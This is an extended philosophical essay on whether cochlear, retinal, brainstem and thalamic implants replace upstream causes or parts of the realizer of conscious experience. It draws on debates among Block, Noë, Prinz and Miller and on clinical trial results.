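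Both tests leave one way to argue that the eye or ear is part of the realizer. Some philosophers think that action and the world help realize ordinary perception, and they can say that hallucinating a face is a different kind of experience from seeing one. If so, the tests show only that the brain can realize the hallucination.

### The mutual manipulability test

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a more general way to distinguish a mechanism's components from things that merely affect it. A component must be part of the mechanism. Changing the component must change what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does must change the component.

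For example, turning up the gas under a pan of water makes the water boil harder. But lowering the air pressure above the pan also makes it boil harder, and this doesn't change the flame, so the flame isn't a component of the boiling. With bubble formation, the dependence runs both ways, because preventing bubbles stops the boiling and making the water boil produces bubbles.

To test hearing in the same way, a researcher could first damage some hair cells and find that tones sound fainter. She could then ask volunteers to imagine a tone in a silent room. If their auditory cortex responds and their hair cells do not, the hair cells fail the second half of the test. The auditory cortex is still a candidate if changing it also changes what people hear.

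The researcher can't change an experience without first changing something physical. If she plays a tone instead of asking people to imagine one, the experience and the hair cells both change, so the hair cells appear to pass the test. A defender of the test can reply that playing a tone isn't a fair way to test the hair cells, because it changes the experience by changing them. But the same objection applies to the cortex, since asking someone to imagine a tone may change activity in the auditory cortex, which then causes the experience somewhere else. To choose a fair way of changing the experience, the researcher would already have to know which stages cause it and which realize it.

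The requirement that a component be part of the mechanism is also a problem. Everyone agrees that bubbles are part of boiling, but materialists and dualists disagree about whether nerve activity is part of an experience, and no experiment in this test addresses that question.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to look for difference-makers instead of correlates. A pattern of brain activity is a difference-maker for an experience if intervening on that activity changes the experience. They point out that causes take time to produce their effects, whereas constitution holds at a single moment, but they think the logic of difference-making is similar for both. They acknowledge that extending this logic from causes to constituents has been controversial, and side with those who find it ultimately unproblematic.

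Klein and colleagues recognize that difference-makers are easy to find. A well-lit banana, for example, is a difference-maker for the experience of yellow. Researchers could count only constitutive difference-makers, but they would still need a way to identify them. Klein and colleagues prefer to keep all difference-makers and rank them by how informative they are. A radio's tuning dial is more informative than a switch because it has many settings that each select a different station. The banana ranks low because it can change a lot without affecting the colour someone sees, and it makes no difference to someone who is not paying attention.

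This ranking helps explain experience, but it doesn't separate causes from realizers. For example, the choice of electrode in a cochlear implant works much like a tuning dial, yet it is most naturally understood as a cause of what the user hears.

### Miller's problem

Tononi and Koch say in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that inducing an NCC produces the corresponding experience and disabling it eliminates the experience. An upstream cause could behave the same way. For example, a current in the auditory nerve makes a person hear something, and cutting the nerve stops them from hearing outside sounds through that ear.

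Miller uses the name "correlation/constitution distinction problem" for the difficulty of telling the correlates of an experience from its constituents. In papers from 2001 and 2007, he argued that no obvious combination of recording, disabling and stimulating brain activity would solve it. Recording finds too many correlates. If researchers disable one of them and the experience disappears, the activity may only have supported the realizer. If the experience remains, the activity could still be a redundant constituent, one of several that normally make up the experience when fewer would be enough. If they stimulate an inactive correlate and an experience follows, the stimulation might have worked by activating a constituent further along.

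He compares the search for a minimal NCC to the game Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower until it falls. The standing tower represents an experience, and each block represents a correlated brain activity. If researchers remove every block they can without the tower falling, the remaining blocks are minimally sufficient for the experience. But some of these may be upstream causes that the realizer can't work without, and some of the removed blocks may have been redundant constituents.

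Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that redundant constituents can be ignored because they make no difference to the experience. Miller replied that scientists would still want to know whether there is redundancy and why. That is a fair reason to study it, but it matters less for deciding what an implant has replaced. A total realizer, in the strict sense, has no redundant parts except duplicates that always vary together. If stimulation or injury separates a stage from the experience, the stage isn't a duplicate of that sort. So losing a redundant part would not count as losing part of the total realizer, whatever it tells us about how brains normally work.

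By 2014 Miller had become somewhat more hopeful about an experiment that no one can yet do in people. Researchers would first map all the activity that closely correlates with an experience, then suppress all of it while keeping the person generally conscious. They would then stop suppressing one piece at a time and stimulate it. If the experience appeared while the other correlates were still suppressed, the stimulated activity could not have produced it by triggering one of them. This would be the strongest available evidence that the stimulated activity is a constituent of the experience. The closest existing technique is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can turn them on or off, but researchers are a long way from being able to use it harmlessly in humans for this purpose.

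Researchers could test whether V1 helps realize the experience of motion or only sustains activity in MT/V5 by keeping MT/V5 active artificially while V1 was silent and asking the person what they saw. If the person still saw motion, V1 would have been a sustaining cause. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret because, as Miller concedes, stimulating a constituent alone might fail to produce the experience if it needs working connections to other active areas.

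All the tests share this difference between their two possible results. To rule a stage out, researchers need good evidence that an experience of the relevant kind occurs without it. Critics can object that the stage was not really silent or that the brain had reorganized, but researchers can investigate those objections. To rule a stage in, they would have to exclude every later stage it might be acting on and show that it isn't just keeping the realizer going. The usual comparisons between experiences can't do this. As Klein and colleagues note, comparing seeing a face with seeing a house leaves out whatever activity both experiences need. Chalmers also thinks that current methods can give good negative evidence, while positive claims about NCCs remain "suggestive but highly speculative".

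There is quite strong evidence that the outer parts of the sensory pathways are not realizers of experience. Some people hear ringing in an ear that has no auditory nerve, and some see faces and figures without working eyes. The evidence that any particular cortical area is a realizer is weaker.

### What a device can do to a stage

What an implant shows about experience depends both on whether the stage it affects is a realizer and on whether it bypasses, drives or replaces that stage. To sort real devices, these three terms need exact conditions:

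- A device *bypasses* a stage if it activates something later in the pathway, so that the stage contributes nothing to the resulting experience. The stage may be dead, or it may be healthy but have no part in what happens.
- A device *drives* a stage if it imposes activity on the person's own tissue there, and that tissue then does its usual work or something close to it.
- A device *replaces* a stage if the tissue there is missing or silent and the device does its work. It has to take in what the tissue would have taken in and pass on what the tissue would have passed on.

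A magnetic coil held over MT/V5 bypasses the retina and stimulates MT/V5, but it doesn't replace either one. The flash the person sees is evidence about which living tissue the experience needs, but not evidence that a coil can realize an experience.

Replacement also comes in degrees. A chip might do only one of a stage's jobs, like a substitute for MT/V5 that only sends signals forward. A device can also replace a stage's function so crudely that the experience changes. We then have to ask whether the new experience still depends on what the device does, or whether the remaining tissue produces it from very little input.

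Electronics could become part of a realizer only by replacing neural tissue. Even then, as with Chorost's hearing, researchers can't tell from the patient's report whether the device realizes the experience or only causes it. Turning the device off wouldn't settle this either, because the patient could lose the experience either way. Researchers would need independent evidence that the original tissue had been part of the realizer.

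## Where input ends and the experiencing system begins

Whether a cochlear implant only supplies input to the system that hears depends on where input ends. The transducer is a natural boundary but an imprecise one, because "a component that turns a physical stimulus into a signal the nervous system can use" could describe a single hair cell, the whole inner ear or, at a stretch, the ear and the auditory nerve together.

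Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who thought of the mind as a computer working on symbols, gave a stricter definition in the 1980s. A transducer in his sense meets four conditions:

- A physicist could describe everything it responds to, for example as light of a certain wavelength and intensity.
- It puts out a symbol, meaning a state that the mind's computations can use.
- Physical laws explain how it gets from the stimulus to the symbol, with no inference in between.
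- It is stimulus-bound, at least roughly. What it puts out depends on the stimulus and not on what the person believes, wants or expects.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who shared this picture of the mind, distinguished transducers from what he called input systems. A transducer's output tracks the pattern of stimulation at the body's surface. An input system uses that output to infer how things are arranged in the world, such as whether one object is in front of another.

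### The retina and the cochlea

A photoreceptor meets Pylyshyn's conditions fairly well. Light changes the shape of a pigment molecule, which leads to a change in the cell's voltage. The retina as a whole is harder to classify because its later cells process the signal. In rabbits and mice, some ganglion cells respond strongly to movement in one direction and hardly at all to the opposite movement. Pylyshyn could still count the whole retina as a transducer, since a physicist can describe a moving patch of light and the animal's beliefs have little effect on the response. Fodor's distinction is harder to apply, because a cell that detects movement arguably does part of an input system's work.

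The cochlea is hard to reconcile with the condition that a transducer be stimulus-bound. Its inner hair cells send most of the signal to the brain, while its outer hair cells amplify the vibration by lengthening and shortening in time with it. Fibres from the superior olivary complex in the brainstem end on the outer hair cells and can reduce this amplification, so the same sound can produce different signals depending on what the brainstem is doing. Even if only the inner hair cells count as transducers, the brainstem has already influenced the vibration that reaches them.

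A standard cochlear implant receives no signals from the brainstem, so it doesn't replace this loop. The loop may well improve hearing, especially in noisy places, but implant users can evidently experience sound without it.

A better definition of a transducer wouldn't tell us where experience begins, because Pylyshyn and Fodor wanted to know where computation begins, and a brain may do a lot of computing before anyone experiences anything. Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, quote the vision scientists Davida Teller and E. N. Pugh, who used the term "bridge locus" for the neurons whose activity is the immediate substrate of seeing. Nobody knew where these neurons were, but Teller and Pugh expected most of their colleagues to agree that they were "certainly not in the retina", since the right stimulation further along the visual pathway would presumably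 produce the same perception without a retina.

If they are right, the retina is upstream of experience even though it is central nervous tissue and performs computations. A retinal implant could then take over some of the central nervous system's computing without replacing any part of a realizer.

### Block's problem of inputs

Functionalists can't leave the boundary vague, because they define mental states partly by their relations to inputs and outputs. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), sets out how these definitions work. A functionalist starts with a psychological theory, T, which describes how mental states, inputs and outputs cause one another. She then replaces each word for a mental state with a variable:

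x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ, I₁ … Iₖ, O₁ … Oₘ) and x has Fⱼ]

The Fs stand for unspecified states, the Is for inputs and the Os for outputs, and Fⱼ is the variable that replaced "pain". On this definition, x is in pain if x is in a state with the causes and effects that pain has in T. In Block's toy theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The definition mentions the skin damage, the "ouch" and the brow, but not pain or worry. So a functionalist has to say what counts as an input, though she can leave open what pain is made of.

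Block argues that every way of specifying a mind's inputs and outputs either excludes creatures that have minds, which he calls chauvinism, or includes things that don't, which he calls liberalism. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, the definition excludes intelligent snakes. If inputs are nerve impulses, it excludes every machine. A separate definition for each species would not explain what all creatures in pain have in common, and it would leave out creatures that could exist but don't.

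The functionalist could instead require only that a system have some inputs, related to its states in the right way. But then a wealthy enough hobbyist could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits, debits and growth rates had the same organization as a person. Block thinks that if anything about minds is certain, it is that an economy would not have one.

Block also imagines someone so badly burned that she can communicate only through her brain waves. An exciting thought produces a pattern that her listeners read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. They reply with bursts of electricity that affect her brain. Her brain is therefore part of her input and output devices. Functionalists hold that no single physical description fits all the states that could realize pain. He concludes that no single physical description fits all possible inputs either, because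 the states that realize minds can also be part of an input device.

Block calls this a burden-of-proof argument rather than a refutation. It is weaker against a claim about human hearing than against a general theory of mind. Someone asking what Chorost's implant replaced can stipulate that the inputs to hearing are impulses in the auditory nerve, without having to account for snakes. That puts the implant outside the system. But they could also stipulate that the inputs are sounds that reach the head, which puts the implant inside. Functionalism itself doesn't favour either choice.

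Even if inputs are defined as nerve impulses, the boundary of the experiencing system could be drawn in several places, because impulses pass between parts of the brain as well as into it. Block points out that each cerebral hemisphere receives inputs from the other and might have the organization of a sentient being by itself.

The stipulation about the auditory nerve also fails when she generalizes from implants to systems built entirely from silicon. Those systems have no nerve impulses, so anyone who makes that argument needs a boundary between input and experiencing system that applies to both cases.

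### Perceiving as an activity

Some philosophers reject the idea that perception is something a brain does with its inputs. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, describes perceiving as a way of acting. His model is a blind person who gradually gets to know a cluttered space by tapping around it. The exploring is itself the perceiving, not a way to gather material for a later act of perception. The summary of his book *Action in Perception* describes perception as a skilful activity of the whole body rather than a process in the brain. In Noë's version of this enactive view, the most important skill is practical knowledge of how sensations change as one moves.

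Noë and Thompson give the example of a cat behind a picket fence. A viewer sees only strips of the cat, but the whole cat seems present. They explain this by the viewer's implicit understanding that she could bring the hidden parts into view by moving her head. If experience depends on skills like these, they argue, it is questionable whether any brain state is sufficient for it. They say that neural processes causally enable perception but do not constitute it. This reverses the usual reply to the argument from implants, because it classes the brain's own activity as an enabling cause.

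Susan Hurley held a related but more complicated view, in which *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* separates two claims. The first is that, at the level of mechanism, sensory inputs and motor outputs continually affect each other. For example, when people with a paralysed eye try to look to one side, the scene can seem to move although the image on the retina has not changed. The second is that, at the level of the whole person or animal, perception and agency depend on each other constitutively, so nothing could perceive unless it could also act.

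According to the paper, Hurley doesn't simply infer the claim about perception and agency from the claim about mechanism. She starts from the fact that what a person sees and hears at one time belongs to a single point of view. Kant explained this unity by the person's ability to think of each experience as her own. Hurley thought this required too much of animals, but agreed that the unity depends on some capacity for agency. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that hair cells help realize the experience of a tone. An animal could need to be able to act to have a point of view, while each of its experiences consisted in brain activity.

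Wilson allows a realizer to include the surroundings. He calls a total realization "wide" if part of it is outside the individual who has the property. His clearest example is an organism's fitness, because two physically identical organisms can have different chances of survival in different places. The total realization of one organism's 0.7 probability of surviving therefore includes its environment. He extends this to beliefs and to some of the computations in early vision, but his examples don't include conscious experiences. To apply it to implants, one would have to show that hearing a tone is realized partly outside the individual, as fitness is, rather than entirely inside, as blood pressure is.

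The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had a different reason to think that minds need transducers. John Searle had argued that someone could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. Harnad replied that symbols can have meaning for a system that can pick out the things they refer to. Picking them out requires real sensors, since a simulated eye doesn't turn light into anything. He also suspected that much of the brain does analogue work like that of the sense organs, so that removing the transducers would not leave a computer.

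According to Harnad's argument, transduction is a condition for having a certain kind of mind. It doesn't follow that the transducer is part of every experience. For example, someone may need to have seen faces to dream of one, but her eyes are closed while she dreams.

### The critics and the enactive answer

In a 2005 review of Noë's book, Block objected that experience could depend causally on movement without movement being any part of what constitutes it. He thought the brain was enough for experience. He had already argued, in *Behaviorism Revisited*, that a major strand of Noë's earlier work with Kevin O'Regan was a non-standard kind of behaviourism.

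Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, applies the causal objection to Noë's evidence piece by piece. For example, an image that stays fixed on the retina soon fades, which Noë takes to show that perception requires movement. Prinz compares this to a motion-sensitive lamp, whose brightness doesn't consist in movement even though the lamp lights up only when something moves.

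Paul Bach-y-Rita built an apparatus that provides what Prinz calls prosthetic vision without an implant. It converts video from a camera on a pair of glasses into a pattern of electrical pulses on the torso or tongue. After training, blind users can identify shapes, avoid obstacles and tell when one object overlaps another. Noë thinks their experience becomes like vision because they learn to respond to the pulses as sighted people respond to what they see.

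Prinz doubts that the experience is visual at all. Drivers can feel the surface of the road through a car, and people who know what a smoke alarm means don't smell smoke when they hear it. Some users describe their experience as visual, but Prinz suggests that those who once had sight may be forming visual images from memory. He adds that someone blind from birth could not recognize an experience as visual. The reports are therefore hard to interpret. But even if Noë is right about them, the experience is visual because of something the user has learned, and the camera could still be only a cause.

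Paralysis is a more direct test of whether perception requires movement. Prinz notes that people still perceive after spinal injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles, and the destruction of motor cortex by Lou Gehrig's disease. Kenneth Aizawa, another critic, cites people who stayed awake while a drug paralyzed all their voluntary muscles and who could later report what they had heard and felt. Noë can answer that perception requires a skill, which a person may keep when she can't use it. Prinz replies that perception also survives damage to the brain areas that control action, including those in the parietal cortex. His claim is too sweeping, since parietal damage often leaves people unaware of things on one side. But if the skill survives total paralysis, it could consist entirely in the state of the brain, and then it gives no reason to count the ear as part of the realizer.

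Noë and Prinz also disagree about experiences that surgeons produce by stimulating the brain. According to Prinz, Noë says that stimulation has produced only very simple sensations, such as flashes of light. Prinz replies that patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield heard songs and conversations and relived scenes from their past. Only a small minority of Penfield's patients reported such experiences, but a few cases are enough to show that stimulation can produce them.

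Noë also suggests that the scientist and the electrode might be part of what the experience depends on. Prinz answers that the same scientist can produce different experiences by stimulating different areas, and that a machine could replace the scientist. The second point is stronger. The variation in experience proves little by itself, since what an implant user hears also varies with the choice of electrode. If different sources produced the same neural activity and the same experience, that would be good evidence that the source was only a cause.

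Noë accepts that dreams may depend on the brain alone, but says that they differ from waking perception, which involves contact with the world. Prinz thinks that colours and shapes in dreams are often just like those in waking life, and that the main difference is the order of events. He says that Noë would have to show that experience can change when the environment changes and the brain stays the same. This demand is unfair, because a person whose brain was exactly the same would give exactly the same report even if their experience had changed.

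Enactivists therefore need a different kind of reason. In *Phenomenological constraints*, Roberts (2017) describes one that he thinks most of them rely on, which is that a good account of what an experience consists in should resemble the experience in structure. Enactivists think that perceiving seems to perceivers like interacting with the world, so they look for its constituents in the interaction between brain, body and environment. However, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin say that their version of enactivism is compatible with experience depending only on the brain. Roberts argues that this conflicts with the requirement that the account resemble the experience.

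The demand is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the experiencing system extends beyond the head. Noë and Thompson themselves warn against confusing what an experience represents with how the brain represents it. When someone sees a continuous patch of brightness, for instance, the neural activity responsible need not be continuous. Similarly, an experience of interacting with the world need not include that interaction as a part. So the evidence from dreams and paralysis still favours locating the experiencing system in the brain, though it isn't conclusive.

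### What each view implies for implants

If experience consists in brain activity, the cochlear implant replaced only an upstream cause, and the reply to the argument from implants stands.

On Noë's view, the implant is more like the blind person's stick. It is part of the activity of locating a sound, but the skill belongs to Chorost. When he turns his head, the signal from the implant changes, and he can learn to use those changes to tell where the sound comes from.

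Suppose instead that the whole loop through the world helps realize his hearing. Then the implant did replace part of a total realizer. But when he talks on the phone, the handset and the telephone network are part of the loop too. By the same reasoning, a caller with healthy ears has electronics in the realizer of her experience, and nobody thinks that telephone calls show that silicon systems could be conscious. So if the implant counts as part of the realizer only because it is in the loop, the premise of the argument from implants is true but doesn't support the conclusion.

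Harnad could more usefully conclude that an artificial transducer can do enough of what a natural one does to connect a mind with the sounds around it. That would matter to someone building a robot, who might otherwise worry that only living sense organs can do this, but it would not help her decide whether the rest of the robot could be made of silicon.

Some enactivists would resist the conclusion even if they accepted that the implant was part of the realizer. As Roberts explains, the founders of enactivism held that cognition is continuous with the processes by which living organisms maintain themselves. An implant can join a loop that runs through a living body, but a system made only of silicon would have no living body.

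## Implants in the ear, eye, brainstem and thalamus

Surgeons can feed an artificial signal into the nervous system at almost any stage between the sense organs and the cortex. To classify a device, we need to know which stage the patient has lost, what the electronics do, where their signal enters the pathway, and what native tissue then does with it.

### The cochlear implant

Most people who get a cochlear implant have lost many or all of their hair cells but still have enough of the auditory nerve to carry a signal. The implant's processor splits sound into frequency bands. According to Styler's *Cochlear Implants and Hearing*, it then measures the strength of each band and converts it into electrical pulses, which it sends to the electrodes about 900 to 1,800 times a second. Neighbouring electrodes interfere with each other, so one common method uses only the electrodes for the loudest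 bands, often 8 to 10. *Distinct cortical encoding of acoustic and electrical cochlear stimulation* (Hight, Insanally and colleagues, 2025) reports that human implants generally have 12 to 22 channels and that more than a million people have received one.

The pulses enter the pathway at the auditory nerve, and native tissue does all the later processing. Differences between users suggest how much that tissue contributes. Styler reports that adults who went deaf after learning to speak typically recognize about 35 to 45% of single words and score 65 to 80% on sentences. Adults who were deaf before they learned a spoken language generally don't learn to recognize words, even though nearly all users can detect sound. Both groups have the same electronics, so the difference most likely lies in what their brains have learned to do with the signal.

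Hight and colleagues studied how the implant changes activity further along the pathway, in the auditory cortex. They laid a grid of 60 electrodes over the cortex of anaesthetized rats and recorded its responses to tones and, after deafening the animals, to an eight-channel implant. In both conditions, a computer program could identify the stimulus from the cortical activity. But a program trained on the responses to tones was essentially useless for the responses to the implant, even in the same animals. The researchers suggest that the pitch people hear through an implant is fundamentally different from the pitch of a sound. This conclusion is tentative, since the rats were unconscious and the journal's reviewers wanted the claim adapted to the precision of the measurements.

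If replacing the hair cells changes the experience, that doesn't show that the hair cells helped to realize it. The implant also changes activity in the cortex, so anyone who thinks that hearing is realized in the cortex would expect the experience to change too.

Some people still hear ringing after surgeons have cut the auditory nerve, so we can be fairly sure that the hair cells a cochlear implant replaces are an upstream cause of auditory experience.

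### A silicon chip in the retina

In geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina die. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested an implant that takes over their function. Surgeons slide the implant, a silicon chip two millimetres wide with 378 pixels, under the damaged part of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, and a projector in the glasses sends the image to the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel converts this light into a current that stimulates nearby bipolar cells.

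The retinal implant supports the argument from implants better than the cochlear implant does. Photoreceptors, unlike hair cells, are neurons in the central nervous system, so silicon has replaced central neurons in patients with retinal implants.

The trial included 38 people with an average age of 79. After a year, the researchers were able to test 32 of them, and 26 could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before the operation. Without the glasses, participants' vision did not improve on average. The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer designed it and analysed the data. But participants with dead photoreceptors would be unlikely to improve this much without the device.

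Participants could use the glasses to magnify the image up to 12 times. Without magnification, their average acuity was about 20/417, meaning they could see at 20 feet what people with normal sight can see at 417 feet. This is almost exactly the limit set by the pixel size. The detail in what they saw therefore depended on the silicon, but this doesn't make the silicon part of the experience. A television camera with a coarse sensor also limits the detail viewers can see, and nobody thinks the sensor helps to realize their experience.

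With PRIMA, the patient's own tissue still does most of the retina's processing. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* notes that the inner retinal neurons largely survive when photoreceptors die. The chip stimulates the bipolar cells, and the signal then passes through the ganglion cells, the lateral geniculate nucleus and the visual cortex as usual. An older implant, Argus II, sat on the inner surface of the retina and stimulated ganglion cells directly, so it bypassed the bipolar cells as well. It also stimulated fibres from more distant ganglion cells, which Holz and colleagues say distorted the map of the visual field. They report much lower acuity for Argus II, which they also attribute to the wide spacing of its electrodes. PRIMA may therefore give better vision partly because it leaves more of the processing to living tissue, so its improvement over Argus II doesn't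 suggest that engineers are getting closer to replacing the tissue that realizes vision.

The lens in the glasses is transparent, so participants can see natural and artificial images at the same time. They see the edges of a scene with living photoreceptors and the centre with the silicon chip. People who have lost both eyes can still have visual hallucinations, which is good evidence that photoreceptors cause visual experience rather than help to realize it. If so, the chip and the surviving photoreceptors are two sources of input to the same visual system. If photoreceptors did help to realize visual experience, part of each participant's visual field would now be realized in silicon and the rest in living cells.

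PRIMA replaced photoreceptors, but the same evidence applies to the rest of the retina. An implant that replaced every cell in the eye would still replace only an upstream cause of visual experience, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the retina is more than a transducer.

### The auditory brainstem implant

Some people have tumours on both auditory nerves, usually because of a genetic condition called neurofibromatosis type 2. The tumours, or the operations to remove them, can destroy both nerves. A cochlear implant can't help patients who have lost both nerves, because it works by stimulating the nerve. Surgeons can instead place a small pad of electrodes on the cochlear nucleus, where the nerve would have delivered its signal.

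The brainstem implant's electronics are otherwise much like those of a cochlear implant. As Styler describes it, a processor divides sound into bands and turns the bands into pulses, which the brain then has to interpret. The pad has about 12 to 24 electrodes, depending on the model. Most users can hear sounds, which helps them read lips, but only a minority can follow speech by sound alone.

The auditory brainstem implant bypasses the auditory nerve, since it receives nothing from the hair cells and sends nothing along the nerve. We can also think of it as a crude replacement for the inner ear and nerve together, if we treat them as one stage that turns sound into activity in the cochlear nucleus. On both descriptions, the implant drives the cochlear nucleus, and the patient's own brainstem, midbrain, thalamus and cortex process the resulting activity.

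Brainstem implant users who have lost both auditory nerves can still hear. They fill a gap in the evidence from tinnitus, which comes mostly from people who still have one auditory nerve. An auditory nerve mainly carries signals from one place to another, and the implant's dozen electrodes only start the signal in the brainstem, where the nerve would have delivered it. It would therefore be surprising if the electrodes could take over the nerves' part in the realizer of an experience, though someone could say that they do, just as someone could say that a cochlear implant takes over the part of the hair cells.

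### Why being in the brain is not enough

The cochlear nucleus, in the brainstem, comes immediately after the auditory nerve, so an implant there skips only one more stage than a cochlear implant does. Although it acts on the brain itself, it may not be much stronger evidence about experience than a device in the ear. Depth in the head is a poor guide to a device's position in a sensory pathway, since sound signals reach the brainstem, which is deep in the head, before they reach the auditory cortex, which is near the surface.

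The cochlear nucleus is probably an upstream cause as well. Penfield's patients heard songs and voices when he stimulated their cortex, although no sound had triggered the usual activity in the cochlear nucleus. The evidence is weaker than for the ear, because fibres run from the auditory cortex back towards the brainstem, so stimulating the cortex might also have activated the cochlear nucleus.

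If hearing a tone consists partly in activity in the cochlear nucleus, then the brainstem implant stimulates part of a realizer. But the neurons that fire are still the patient's own, and the electronics replace only the ear and nerve that used to make them fire. So we can be more confident that the implant hasn't replaced part of a realizer than that the cochlear nucleus isn't part of one.

### Stimulating the midbrain and the visual thalamus

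If tumours or surgery have damaged the cochlear nucleus, surgeons can put electrodes in the inferior colliculus, in the midbrain. Few people have had this implant. The first version had 20 electrodes on a single shaft. Early patients heard sounds and got some help with lip-reading, but they didn't learn to understand speech by sound alone. The implant bypasses the auditory nerve, the cochlear nucleus and the superior olivary complex, but the thalamus and cortex still process the signal.

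If these users can hear, the earlier brainstem stages don't have to supply the signal. But the cochlear nucleus may still be alive, and it receives fibres from the inferior colliculus, so we can't be sure it is inactive while the user listens.

Hearing tends to be worse with brainstem and midbrain implants than with cochlear implants, but there are simpler explanations than that the stages they skip are part of the experience. Those stages do a lot of processing that the electronics don't reproduce, such as comparing the two ears. Electrodes are also hard to place accurately in such small structures, and many of the patients have tumours or scars there. These problems can degrade the signal that reaches the cortex, which would make hearing poor wherever hearing is realized.

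For vision, the corresponding place to stimulate is the lateral geniculate nucleus in the thalamus. A device there could in principle help people who have lost their eyes or optic nerves, whom a retinal implant can't help. Most of the work so far has been in animals. In one experiment, researchers trained monkeys to look towards spots of light, then passed small currents through electrodes in this nucleus. The monkeys moved their eyes as if a spot had appeared in the matching part of their visual field. This suggests they saw phosphenes, though eye movements are only indirect evidence of experience.

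The lateral geniculate nucleus is harder to classify than the cochlear nucleus. Textbooks often call it a relay, but it receives more connections from the visual cortex than from the retina. It could therefore be part of a loop that helps to realize visual experience, as Block suggests for V1 in seeing motion, though nobody has shown this. Even if it is, electrodes in a living lateral geniculate nucleus only stimulate it, without replacing it. A replacement would have to receive signals from both the retina and the cortex and send the right signals back to the cortex.

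### Keeping the brain awake

The brainstem and thalamus also help keep the brain awake. If a stimulator that acts on this system works, it affects whether the patient is alert, and perhaps whether they have experiences at all. Unlike a sensory implant, it doesn't supply the brain with information about the world.

Choi, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation*, explain that the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus receives signals from arousal centres in the brainstem and has connections throughout the brain, including the cortex. Because its connections are so widespread, the nucleus loses some input from each place where an injury damages fibres. It then becomes less active, and so do the areas that depend on it, even if they are largely intact. This account, called the mesocircuit hypothesis, implies that electrically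 stimulating the central thalamus could restore activity in these areas.

*Behavioural improvements with thalamic stimulation after severe traumatic brain injury* (Schiff, Giacino and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of this idea in a 38-year-old man. He had been in a minimally conscious state for more than six years, showing signs of awareness only from time to time. Brain scans showed that his language network had survived but that his brain's overall metabolism was very low. The researchers implanted electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides. Within 48 hours of the operation, stimulation made his heart beat faster, kept his eyes open and made him turn his head quickly towards a voice.

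Two months later they began to try different settings. He had not spoken an intelligible word in 33 assessments over the previous six months, but he did two days after continuous stimulation began.

During the main six months of the study, the stimulator alternated between 30 days on and 30 days off. The design was double-blind, so the people assessing him did not know whether it was on. When it was on, he got the highest score for arousal significantly more often. He was also better at chewing and swallowing food and at complete movements, such as bringing a cup to his mouth. His ability to name objects did not differ significantly. His scores for communication and on one of the movement scales didn't differ either, probably because they were already near the top of the scale in both conditions. A statistical model attributed nearly all the systematic change to the stimulation and very little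 to gradual recovery.

This is good evidence that stimulation changed what one man did, but weaker evidence that it changed whether he had experiences. He was already conscious some of the time, and someone who can start and finish actions more easily may show more signs of awareness without being aware more often. Choi and colleagues later wrote that stimulation had restored him to "a conscious, behaving state", which is a stronger claim than the original results support.

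### Later trials

A later trial tested people with less severe problems. Bai and Erickson (2023), in *Brain implants revive cognitive abilities long after traumatic brain injury*, describe five participants who had recovered consciousness but still had trouble concentrating, remembering and planning, years after their injuries. After 90 days with their stimulators on for 12 hours a day, they were on average 32% faster at a test of connecting letters and numbers with lines. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (2023) reports improvements of 15 to 52%, so all five exceeded the researchers' target of 10%.

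The researchers also planned to switch off half of the stimulators without telling the participants which ones. Two of the five refused because of the risk. Only one of the other three had the stimulator switched off, and after three weeks that person was 34% slower. With so few people and almost no comparison group, it's difficult to separate the effect of stimulation from the effects of practice or expectation.

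Choi and colleagues tested the same five people's memories of their own lives. The number of memories they could recall in response to cue words rose by an average of 46%, and four of them clearly reported better memory in daily life. They variously described memories that were more vivid, came more often or dated from periods they had been unable to remember. These reports are closer to evidence about experience than a speed test is. One participant took her follow-up recall test with the stimulator off and still did better than before treatment. There was no current during that test, so current can't have been part of the realizer of what she remembered. If stimulation was responsible for the improvement, a better explanation is that it caused some lasting change in her own brain.

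All of these participants were conscious before treatment. The results are less encouraging for people who weren't clearly conscious. *Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis of 49 patients from seven centres who had stimulation of the central thalamus. Thirty-seven were in a vegetative state, sometimes awake but showing no signs of awareness, and 12 were minimally conscious. Seven patients recovered awareness, but all seven had received their implants within a year of the injury, when some patients recover without stimulation. According to the analysis, stimulation improved awareness during the day, but there wasn't enough evidence to say that it changed the course of recovery.

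A hospital study of 365 patients had much more favourable results. Consciousness improved within a year in 12 of the 37 patients who had deep brain stimulation, compared with 14 of the 328 who did not. But doctors decided who would have the operation, and Liu and colleagues think the doctors probably chose patients who were more likely to recover. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups, but this is no substitute for a randomized trial with sham stimulation.

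An experiment in monkeys is better evidence that the central thalamus affects consciousness. Researchers anaesthetized the monkeys and stimulated the central thalamus while the drug was still acting. The monkeys showed signs of arousal, and patterns of cortical activity associated with consciousness returned. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus did not have these effects, so the location matters. The claim that the monkeys had experiences again is still an inference.

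### Is arousal part of the realizer?

If the central thalamus helps make people conscious, activity there might be part of the total realizer of their experiences, or it might be a background condition, like the blood supply.

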